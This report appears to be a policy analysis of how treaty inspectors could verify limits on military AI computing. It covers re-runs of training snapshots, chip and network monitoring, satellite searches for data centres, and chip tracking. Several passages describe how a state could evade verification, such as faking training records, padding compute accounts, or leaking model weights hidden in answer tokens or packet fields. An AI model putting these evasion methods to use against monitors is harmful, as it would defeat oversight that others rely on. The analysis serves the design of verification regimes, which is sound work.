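1. The owner keeps a record of each job, including the program, the data and the results. For a training run, the record also contains snapshots of the model's weights (its internal numbers) at regular intervals. The owner sends the verifier a hash of the record, which fixes the contents without revealing them.
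2. Once the owner can no longer change the record, the verifier picks some of the intervals at random.
3. Computers that both sides trust load the snapshot from the start of each chosen interval, repeat the training, and check whether they arrive at the snapshot from the end. If the job was answering questions rather than training, they repeat a random sample of the answers.
4. The verifier adds up the computing in all the declared jobs and compares the total with what the chips could have done in that time.

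The verifier can re-run a small part of the work and still have a good chance of catching a large lie. Suppose a record has 1,000 equal intervals and the owner has invented 50 of them. By the IAEA's sampling formula, re-running 59 gives a 95% chance of including at least one invented interval. But that is about 6% of the original computing, which for a site with 100,000 chips would take about 5,900 similar chips working for just as long. Taking snapshots ten times as often would cut this to about 600 chips, but the owner would have to store ten times as many snapshots.

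Both sides have to trust the computers that do the re-runs. Under Baker and colleagues' plan, the verifier supplies and guards these machines so that the owner cannot rig the results, while the owner controls everything that leaves the room they are in so that the verifier cannot take the model away. The room might need metal shielding to block radio signals, and the only output could be a single word, "compliant" or "non-compliant".

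The re-runs work best on the same kind of chip as the original job, which creates a harder problem. If a company in the owner's country designed the chip, the chip might contain a hidden function that helps fake the result. The verifier could imitate the chip in software instead, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this would cost around 10,000 times as much, so it would be practical only for tiny samples. Alternatively, the owner could rewrite the program to run on the verifier's own chips.

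### Why re-runs do not match exactly

Even an honestly reported job may give slightly different results when it is run again, because chips round off numbers and the rounding depends on the order in which the numbers are added. A chip that kept only three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008, which it would round up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in parallel and may do so in a different order each time. During training, each small difference then feeds into the next step.

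Models that answer questions have other sources of variation. Most generate words partly at random. Some also send each question to one of several specialised parts of the model, and which part is used can depend on what other questions arrived at the same time.

Baker and colleagues think that owners can remove nearly all this variation when running a model. The owner would record the starting values of the random number generators, and the verifier would repeat whole batches of questions instead of single ones. Calculating in whole numbers would remove most of the rounding problem. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) note in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has recently released software that makes one of its leading models give identical results each time, reportedly with little loss of speed.

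For training, the verifier may have to accept an approximate match. In experiments by Choi and colleagues in 2023, the random differences were small compared with those caused by cheating, but they tested only a few kinds of training. Accepting an approximate match also lets an owner hide information in any mismatch the verifier agrees to overlook.

### Fake jobs and duplicated work

A successful re-run shows that the declared program leads from one snapshot to the next, but not that the owner ever ran it. The owner might have invented a record that took much less computing to produce. For example, the "training data" could contain the finished model in disguise, and the program could just copy it into place.

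An owner could also join records from two different training runs. Only the interval at the join would be false, so re-running 59 of 1,000 intervals at random would include it about 6% of the time. To catch this, the verifier needs tests that take little compute and cover every interval. One test checks for sudden jumps in the weights. Another checks whether the model performs better on the data it was just trained on than on other data, as a model in training normally does.

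The verifier can also require the model's starting weights and the order of its training data to be random, which makes a training record much harder to fake by working backwards. However, the data can't be put in a fixed random order if the model generates it during training, as often happens in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. Baker and colleagues accept that cheaters may find new ways around all these tests.

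Repeated calculations complicate the accounts even when the owner is honest. During training, chips often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, because this can be faster than fetching them from memory, so they perform more operations than the model needs. If the verifier estimated the total number of operations from the chips' power use and compared it with the number the model needs, the repeated operations would look like secret work.

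Baker and colleagues propose counting each necessary operation once and agreeing in advance how many repeats to allow for each. Banning repeats altogether would simplify the accounts but make training much less efficient. The verifier could instead compare the hours of chip time used with an estimate of how many the declared job should take.

A dishonest owner could list the same job twice and use the second slot for something else. To catch this, the verifier would look for near-identical entries and expect the owner to reuse stored results instead of repeating work. An owner could also pad the declared program with calculations that contribute nothing to the result, then skip them and use the time saved for other work. Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest form of inflated accounting to counter.

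### What a 5% gap could hide

AI developers measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform. An H100 can do about 10^15 of these per second at the precision developers commonly use in training. In practice it achieves only part of that speed, a share known as its utilisation. If 100,000 H100s run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they do

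100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

If the verifier can account for 95% of this computing, the missing 5% is about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is roughly three-quarters of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and better algorithms would now get more out of the same amount of computing. To be sure that the gap was less than a tenth of the computing used to train GPT-4, the verifier would have to account for 99.3% of the total. In a data centre ten times as large, the figure would be 99.93%.

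That precision will be hard to reach, because utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the chips and the engineers' skill. Suppose the verifier assumes that 40% is the best anyone could achieve on the declared job. An owner whose engineers have secretly reached 42% could finish the job with almost 5% of the time left over. An honest owner who manages only 36% would seem to be hiding a tenth of its computing. The weather also affects speed, which varied by 1–2% with the time of day when Meta trained its Llama 3 model.

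Baker and colleagues suggest two remedies. The verifier could help honest owners reach the expected efficiency, although few armed forces would want a rival's engineers working on their computers. It could also check whether the chips' pattern of power use over time fits the declared job, since a secret improvement in efficiency might change that pattern.

If the figures still did not match, the verifier would first ask for an explanation and then investigate more closely. In an extreme case, it could demand that the owner switch off the chips during the investigation. A company could survive such a pause, at a high cost, but a government would probably refuse one if its forces were relying on those chips in a crisis.

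### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues don't rely on accounting alone. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check both declared and hidden computing if states built it fully. They give no dates for completing them and no total cost, but their paper does indicate how much work each would take:

| Layer | What it would assure | Readiness in 2025 | Cost or burden |
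|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Each chip ran the declared program, data and model | Early versions on sale, but probably not secure enough | About $120 billion to replace 4 million H100s, if they prove insecure |
| Taps on the links between chips | The data passing between chips fits the declared jobs | No complete method for analysing the data | Redesigned hardware for the strongest version |
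| Power and other sensors, with re-runs | Declared jobs are real and account for the chips' time | Several technical problems unsolved | Perhaps one sensor per chip, plus trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff have a safe way to report a false declaration | Could start soon | Relatively cheap |
| Interviews | Staff accounts agree with the declaration | Could start soon | Relatively cheap |
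| National intelligence | Evidence that does not depend on the owner's cooperation | Already in use for other agreements | No estimate |

The three layers that depend on people are the most ready, and they could also strengthen the technical ones. An owner who wanted to falsify a power meter's readings or alter a chip would need engineers, any of whom might reveal it.

Adding layers of verification does not help much if they all cover the same place. A cheater will choose the easiest route, so the chance of catching one is roughly the chance of detection on that route. If a state can easily hide a second data centre, for instance, even excellent accounts from the first say very little about whether the state is complying.

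### Monitoring from inside or outside the chip

Monitoring built into the chips would be the most precise method. Each chip would sign a certificate of what it had run, and any change the owner made to the certificate would invalidate the signature. The verifier would have direct evidence of the program and data instead of inferring them from power use.

The weakness is that the same chip does the work and reports on it. Intel says researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the technologies that it and its competitor AMD use to protect data and check that hardware is genuine. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules despite its high security rating. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws after selling the chip. If one country's companies design the chips, the other country has to worry about deliberate flaws as well as accidental ones.

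Chips could also block jobs that break the rules. This would enforce a limit as well as verify it, but armed forces would have an obvious reason to object, because a rival who gained control of the mechanism could disable their computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, though that might not reassure a commander much.

Monitoring from outside the chip uses separate devices, such as power meters and taps on network cables. These can be much simpler than an AI chip, so both sides could take samples apart to look for bugs. They could also add the devices to existing data centres. But the verifier has to infer what the chips are doing. Power readings have a margin of error that can conceal a small job. A tap recording everything on a single fast link could fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds or less, so the verifier would have to sample the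 data or analyse it immediately.

Scher and Thiergart describe a compromise in which a secure processor beside each AI chip compares the contents of the chip's memory with the declared job. The casing could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In November 2024, they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. They expected most of the methods in their survey to need years of research, but thought states could often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access.

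### Recording all traffic in and out

In a paper published by Oxford University's AI governance initiative in April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the edge of the data centre instead of each chip. A device on every cable connecting the computers to the outside world would calculate hashes of all the data passing in either direction and send only the hashes to the verifier. The owner would store the data. If the verifier later questioned an hour of activity, the owner would send that hour's data to a trusted facility, which would check it against the hashes and re-run the declared job to see whether it produced the same output.

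Neither side would have to trust the other's electronics, because glass splitters would divide the light in the optical fibres and give each side its own copy of what the other's equipment sent. The owner could then confirm that only hashes reached the verifier, and the verifier could confirm that the owner had not altered the hashes.

The device would also block some subtler ways of smuggling data out. An owner could encode a message in the spare fields of each data packet or in the length of the gaps between packets. The device would overwrite the spare fields with random numbers that both sides had helped generate, and release the packets on a fixed schedule.

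The owner could still run a secret job inside the data centre, but would struggle to get the results out. This restriction might suit a limit on military AI quite well, because a targeting model for a drone is of little use until someone copies it out of the data centre.

However, the owner could smuggle the model out by hiding it in ordinary answers to customers' questions. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that if the verifier tolerates small mismatches in re-runs, each token (a word or piece of a word) could secretly carry about a tenth of a bit. At that rate, 200,000 chips answering questions at full speed could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, in about eight hours. This is a worst case, since it assumes the owner can manipulate every answer, and requiring re-runs to match exactly would greatly reduce the leak.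 The design also assumes that guards can stop anyone from carrying a disk out or setting up a hidden radio link.

#### What engineers have built and tested

In April 2026 the Oxford device existed only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 million bits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans traffic at that speed, so Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months with fairly cheap parts.

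Some other components are more developed. Nvidia sells AI chips with security features that let two parties run an agreed program on their data without having to reveal it to each other. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic. Developers have released a limited version of the signed certificates as open-source software.

Funding has been small for a task of this size. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for devices that combine network taps with tamper-resistant casings, and a further $2–10 million announced in 2025 for monitoring hardware more broadly. No government appears to have tested the whole scheme, from sealed records to final tally, in a working data centre.

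### Classified work in a shared data centre

In a data centre that armed forces share with civilian customers, a verifier who samples jobs at random will eventually pick a classified one.

Even a modest exemption for classified work, which would be the simplest approach, would defeat the purpose of the accounts. If a tenth of the computing in the 100,000-chip example were exempt, that would be 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about one and a half times Epoch AI's estimate of the computing used to train GPT-4. A government could use it for a large training run without making a false declaration.

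Baker and colleagues suggest ways to make the records safer to keep. The military could store its own records instead of leaving them with the cloud company, and delete them within days if the verifier found no discrepancies. Or the verifier could choose a small random sample from the hashes, without seeing the data, and the military would have to keep only that sample. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the questions and answers would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running a large model.

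The military would still have to let the trusted computers process its secrets. Reducing the output to "compliant" or "non-compliant" limits what the verifier can learn, but a secret test might check whether a targeting model can recognise the verifier's newest decoy tanks, and even a one-word answer would be valuable intelligence. The military could rule this out if the verifier disclosed its tests, but the verifier may want to keep them secret so that the military cannot train a model just to pass them.

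Another option is to put the classified work on chips that cannot take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could run a finished model and send out text, but it could not exchange data with other groups fast enough to train a large model efficiently. Inspectors could check the cables and the speed limits without seeing any code.

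At 40% utilisation, a group of 128 H100s could do about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, roughly 2% of the estimated compute used to train GPT-4. The verifier could therefore know the maximum size of the group's work without learning what the work was. The limit would weaken if researchers found better ways to train models over slow connections, and it would not stop smaller jobs.

### Small military models

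Smaller jobs are a serious problem for limits on military AI, because an armed force does not need to train a large model from scratch. It can take an existing one and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on the force's own material. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on a billion tokens of military reports would therefore take

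6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

A hundred H100s at 40% utilisation could do this in about three hours. The 5% gap in the earlier example could hide roughly 37,000 such jobs. To detect one job from the total alone, the verifier would have to account for the computing to within about one part in 700,000. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for much larger projects and acknowledge that small models may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

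Running the finished model takes even less computing. Suppose a headquarters uses it to write 1,000 targeting reports a day, each 2,000 tokens long. At about two operations per weight for each token, a day's reports would take one H100 less than an hour, even at 10% utilisation. The force could run the model on a few chips in a command vehicle, and no declared data centre would have any record of it.

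Even if the force declared the job and a re-run confirmed it, the verifier would learn only that the model had ranked some targets, not whether an officer had studied the list before ordering an attack.

#### Monitoring only military computing

Fujimoto and Benz would restrict only military computing because limits on AI computing in general are contentious. General limits could harm innovation, privacy and economic competitiveness, or shift power in unwelcome ways. Under their plan, participating countries would use tamper-resistant equipment to monitor military computing, much as they do with nuclear material.

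They want experiments on how the amount of computing affects the abilities involved in autonomous weapons, battlefield decisions and strategic planning, to test their hypothesis that it corresponds especially closely to danger in military AI.

The results may well differ between these uses. A larger model might give noticeably better strategic advice, but a drone that only has to recognise a tank may gain little from more computing. The experiments should also count the computing used to train the civilian model that a force starts from. If a developer had trained the 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens, the military's fine-tuning would add less than a ten-thousandth to the total. A researcher who counted only the military's share would wrongly conclude that a very capable system had needed almost no computing.

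A military-only scheme would have the same blind spot, and an armed force could exploit it by training its AI models in a civilian data centre. To rule that out, verifiers would have to check civilian data centres for military work, which would bring back much of the intrusion that Fujimoto and Benz hoped to avoid.

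## Searching for undeclared data centres

Compute accounting covers only the data centres a state declares. To find others, a verifier can look for the buildings, which are large and can use as much electricity as a town, or trace the chips, which come from a handful of factories. Researchers have tried both using public information. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but they don't publish their success rates, so the public attempts are the best available guide to what a search would find.

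### Measuring a data centre from above

Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public database of AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, its analysts get their first leads from news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases. For example, they learned from a newspaper that Amazon was building data centres in Mississippi. Once they knew the county, they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana.

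Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Because the generators burn diesel, the owner of a data centre in the United States normally needs an air quality permit, and the application can reveal how many generators there are and how powerful each one is.

The cooling equipment is the best visible guide to a site's size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its fans and the space it takes up. Its analysts then calculate

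power used by the computers = (capacity of one cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity. With an assumed overhead of 1.1, the building could support about 191 MW of computers.

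Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if the estimate is 100 MW, the true value is usually between 71 and 140 MW. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

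To convert power into computing capacity, the analysts also need to know which chips the data centre contains. They usually infer this from the chips the owner was buying at the time, which adds a second source of error.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, applies the method to a Chinese data centre near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. It estimates that the site has 170 MW of computers, with computing capacity equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

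Construction began in October 2023. The analysts used satellite images to judge when each building began operating. In June 2025 they saw coloured smears on some of the first building's cooling fans. A satellite may record different colours at slightly different moments, so only a spinning fan leaves a smear. In March 2026 they saw what seemed to be water vapour above the same building's cooling towers, but none above another building, which still had a crane over it. By May the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. A third building was running by August.

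This is good evidence that the buildings were operating, but the chip count is less certain. If Epoch AI's usual margin of error applies, the true power could be between 121 and 238 MW. The capacity would then be between about 58,000 and 113,000 H100-equivalents, even if the Huawei chips inside have been identified correctly. The forecast of 141,000 for early 2028 depends on further assumptions, including how full the racks will be.

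Horinger is small by American standards. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Horinger was built openly. An official ceremony marked the start of construction, and a local government announced the paperwork for one of the buildings. The study therefore shows how well outsiders can measure a known site, which is much easier than finding an unknown one.

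### How much the database covers

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, reports that the database's first edition, from November 2025, covered about 15% of the world's leading AI chips. By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 44% of global AI computing capacity, across 86 sites. Its estimate for 3 December was 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI also has to estimate the world total, which it does from chip sales.

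The 46% coverage figure is not the chance that a search would find a hidden site. The database prioritises large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so many of the missing chips are probably in ordinary data centres that nobody has tried to add. A secret site would presumably be harder to find than these. Coverage rose from 15% after a year of extra work, but the owners were mostly not trying to hide their sites.

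The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also describes satellite images as poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Its author knows the method well, having helped Epoch AI analyse images. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so covering all of China once would cost around $144 million. A government could afford this, but would still have to work out which of the buildings were data centres.

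Satellite images are more useful for checking claims about a known place. In April 2025, the builder of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates announced that its steel structures were complete. Images from earlier that month showed that workers had not finished the foundations. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site, but photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

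Overhead images are therefore better for checking whether a declaration is correct than whether it is complete. Even for known sites, they provide only part of the information a verifier wants. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing industry, argued in 2024 that it is difficult to determine the number of chips, their type and a site's power use from such images. Epoch AI's results suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power use, but the images still cannot show the chips.

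### How small a site can a search find?

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier that identifies data centres from satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

They do not report how many sites the sample contained or how often the program mistakenly flagged an ordinary building. If the sample had only ten large sites, a program that detects 74% of large sites on average would still find all ten about 5% of the time. A perfect score on 100 large sites would be much stronger evidence, because even a program that detects 97% on average would find all 100 only about 5% of the time.

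Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 MW as roughly the power needs of 10,000 H100-equivalents. They say smaller data centres are harder to detect because their cooling equipment looks more like that of other buildings. The last column of this table assumes 40% utilisation for 90 days.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Where else it is common | Computing compared with GPT-4's training |
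|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Much larger buildings | About 150% |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | About 15% |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Nearly half of US commercial buildings | About 1.5% |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. A cooling tower would be unusual on a building that size, since only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have one. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container.

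Electricity records are also hard to interpret, because paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power day and night, as data centres do. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw hundreds of megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A verifier also needs the power company's cooperation to see the records, which a hostile state would be unlikely to allow.

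Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a search can find most unconcealed sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They do not think a verifier could rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one near the upper end would be difficult to hide. They warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single study, by Clymer. Smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

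The amount of computing power at the 10 MW threshold also depends on the chips. At Horinger, each megawatt supports only about 480 H100-equivalents, so a 10 MW site with the same chips would have fewer than 5,000. With more efficient chips, a building that looks the same from above would have more computing power.

A treaty might cover clusters far too small for a search to detect reliably. The draft superintelligence treaty sets its threshold for declaring a cluster at 16 H100s, while satellite detection seems to be reliable only from about 10,000 H100s, a size 625 times larger.

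### Three hundred suspects and three real sites

Even an accurate search would mostly flag innocent buildings, because hidden data centres are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country has 30,000 candidate buildings and that three of them are hidden data centres. A search flags 90% of the hidden sites and 1% of the others. On average it will produce

- 3 × 0.90 = 2.7 correct flags;
- 29,997 × 0.01 ≈ 300 false ones.

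Fewer than 1% of the roughly 300 flagged buildings are therefore undeclared data centres. For half the flags to be correct, the search could wrongly flag no more than about one building in 11,000. There is also a 27% chance that the search misses at least one of the three hidden sites, assuming its chances of finding each are independent.

A government could not demand 300 inspections, so analysts would have to do the next checks remotely. They could buy sharper images and count the cooling units, compare older images to see when the equipment arrived, and look up the building's owner, permits and business. They could soon rule out a supermarket by its customers and delivery lorries. Electricity records could also help if the host provided them.

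Suppose each further round of checks keeps 90% of the hidden sites on the list and wrongly keeps 5% of the other buildings:

| After | Hidden sites on the list | Other buildings on the list | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first search | 2.7 | 300 | 0.9% |
| One further round | 2.4 | 15 | 14% |
| Two further rounds | 2.2 | 0.75 | 74% |

A few site visits could then resolve the remaining cases. Human sources, such as employees, might also reveal what a building is for.

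These numbers are too optimistic because they were calculated as if each round were independent of the others. A large hospital has chillers, backup generators and a steady demand for power, so it could look like a data centre in several rounds for the same innocent reason. The best follow-up is to check something the first search did not measure, such as records of chip deliveries. Vibration and noise sensors can also provide different evidence, particularly about underground sites, but someone has to place them near a building already under suspicion.

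Each extra round of filtering also removes some real sites from the list. After two rounds, the list has lost more than a quarter of them on average. A verifier who is more worried about missing a site than about wasting an inspection should stop filtering earlier and accept a longer list.

### Following the chips

A verifier can avoid searching thousands of buildings by following each chip from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines that print the circuits.

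Under their plan, inspectors would register each new chip when it was made and track it through testing, packaging and delivery until technicians installed it in a monitored data centre. Countries in the agreement would normally refuse to send chips anywhere else, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop production. If 1,000 chips left a factory and only 990 arrived, inspectors would know that ten were missing without having to search for an undeclared data centre.

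This works much less well for chips that companies have already sold. Nobody registered those chips for a verifier, and their owners may since have moved or resold them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in its data to the company that owns them. About 1.1 million of the rest were in a general category for China, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify most of these owners but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

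The 15.7 million chips were traced only loosely. According to its *Methodology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates the biggest buyers' Nvidia purchases from Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' figures and the buyers' spending on equipment. These estimates can show roughly how many chips Microsoft has, but not which buildings they are in, and would be unlikely to reveal that 10,000 of them had gone missing.

Totals for a whole country have the same weakness. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two estimates of the computing available to China. One counts shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and access to Western cloud services, and comes to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other starts from the work that Chinese AI companies do and comes to 2.8 million. Its author already knew the first result and admits to a good deal of guesswork, so the close match offers limited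 reassurance. Some of this capacity is outside China, and neither figure shows where the rest is.

Tracking new chips would still make the search for old ones easier. If no new chips could reach a hidden site, a verifier would need to find only those that a state had hidden before the agreement began. Those chips would also provide less and less computing capacity relative to the largest data centres. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued for two years, the largest data centre's capacity would grow almost elevenfold while the hidden site's stayed the same. However, a hidden site that was already large enough to train a targeting model would remain large enough to do so.

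The plan also depends on inspectors getting into the factories. China makes AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out the legal and sovereignty disputes that inspections there would cause. They also leave out consumer graphics chips, which could matter for smaller military models.

Governments could begin with narrower measures. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, supports location checks on chips to help stop buyers from diverting them to unauthorised users. These checks would help enforce American export rules even without a treaty, but they would not cover the chips China makes for itself.

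### Could two governments locate 98.5% of all chips?

The most optimistic estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters whose *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes how the United States and China might jointly slow AI development. Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the text, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group thinks the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

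The estimate assumes that both governments want the deal, share control of the chip supply and let each other's auditors into factories and data centres. Most chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and investigators would trace the others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15.7 million out of 20.2 million, about 78%, uses only public information. Access to confidential sales records could explain much of the difference between the two estimates.

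It is less clear what the missing 1.5% is a share of. Alexander first applies the figure to all existing chips, then says that the United States could be confident of seeing at least 98.5% of China's. 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data is about 300,000, while 1.5% of the 2.7 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to China is about 40,000.

The project's range fits the first reading better. The project estimates that China could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out the plan competently. Since China has only a fraction of the world's computing, 1.4% of the world total could be well over a tenth of its own. Members of the project say they disagreed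 among themselves about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

Critics have mostly questioned how much safety the 98.5% would provide. One commenter in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argued that researchers might find and publish a method efficient enough to produce extremely capable AI on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centres would then fail even if governments had located every one. Another commenter replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing, which would make such a discovery less likely. Defenders also pointed out that the plan tries to slow research on algorithms.

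Alexander accepts part of the criticism. He writes that if academic-grade hardware ever became enough to train dangerous AI, agreements between countries that distrust each other would be impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. He still considers the missing 1.5% tolerable for a time because, by the project's calculations, a secret effort with so little computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

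That reasoning is about superintelligence and gives little reassurance about verifying limits on ordinary military AI. The fine-tuning job described earlier would take about 18 minutes on 1,000 H100s, and a verifier who had located 98.5% of the world's chips could easily miss those 1,000.

### Who is using the data centre?

An undeclared data centre does not always violate a treaty. If the treaty requires states to declare every site above a certain size, failing to declare one is itself a violation, though the verifier must show that the building contains enough chips to count. If the treaty limits only military training runs or targeting software, finding the building does not prove a violation, because its chips may be doing civilian work.

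Even a well-studied site may have unknown users. Epoch AI says it sometimes doesn't know who uses a data centre, or how much of it they use, because AI companies often rent computing under secret arrangements. Its study of the Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia identifies the owner of the chips, Huawei, but not their users. ChinaTalk argues that Washington would need rules requiring providers to identify their customers, or similar measures, to know how China uses its computing. Such rules would apply to providers under American jurisdiction, so they would not cover Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

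A list of organisations with military ties is a reasonable guide to whom to ask first, but it does not show what any of them computed. Strider, a company that sells intelligence about foreign organisations, counts more than 250 AI data centres in China's national network in *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*. The report also identifies 856 organisations behind the country's AI development, many with ties to the armed forces, defence contractors or entities under sanctions. A university with a military contract may use a nearby data centre only to study proteins, while a commercial cloud company with no known military ties may be renting chips to the army.

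To connect a building to a banned use, a verifier would have to get inside or find a witness, and then check the workloads. Even that might not reveal a secret job if the chips had already finished it and the owner had kept no records. The verifier could then report that the state had hidden a data centre, but not whether its armed forces had ever used it.
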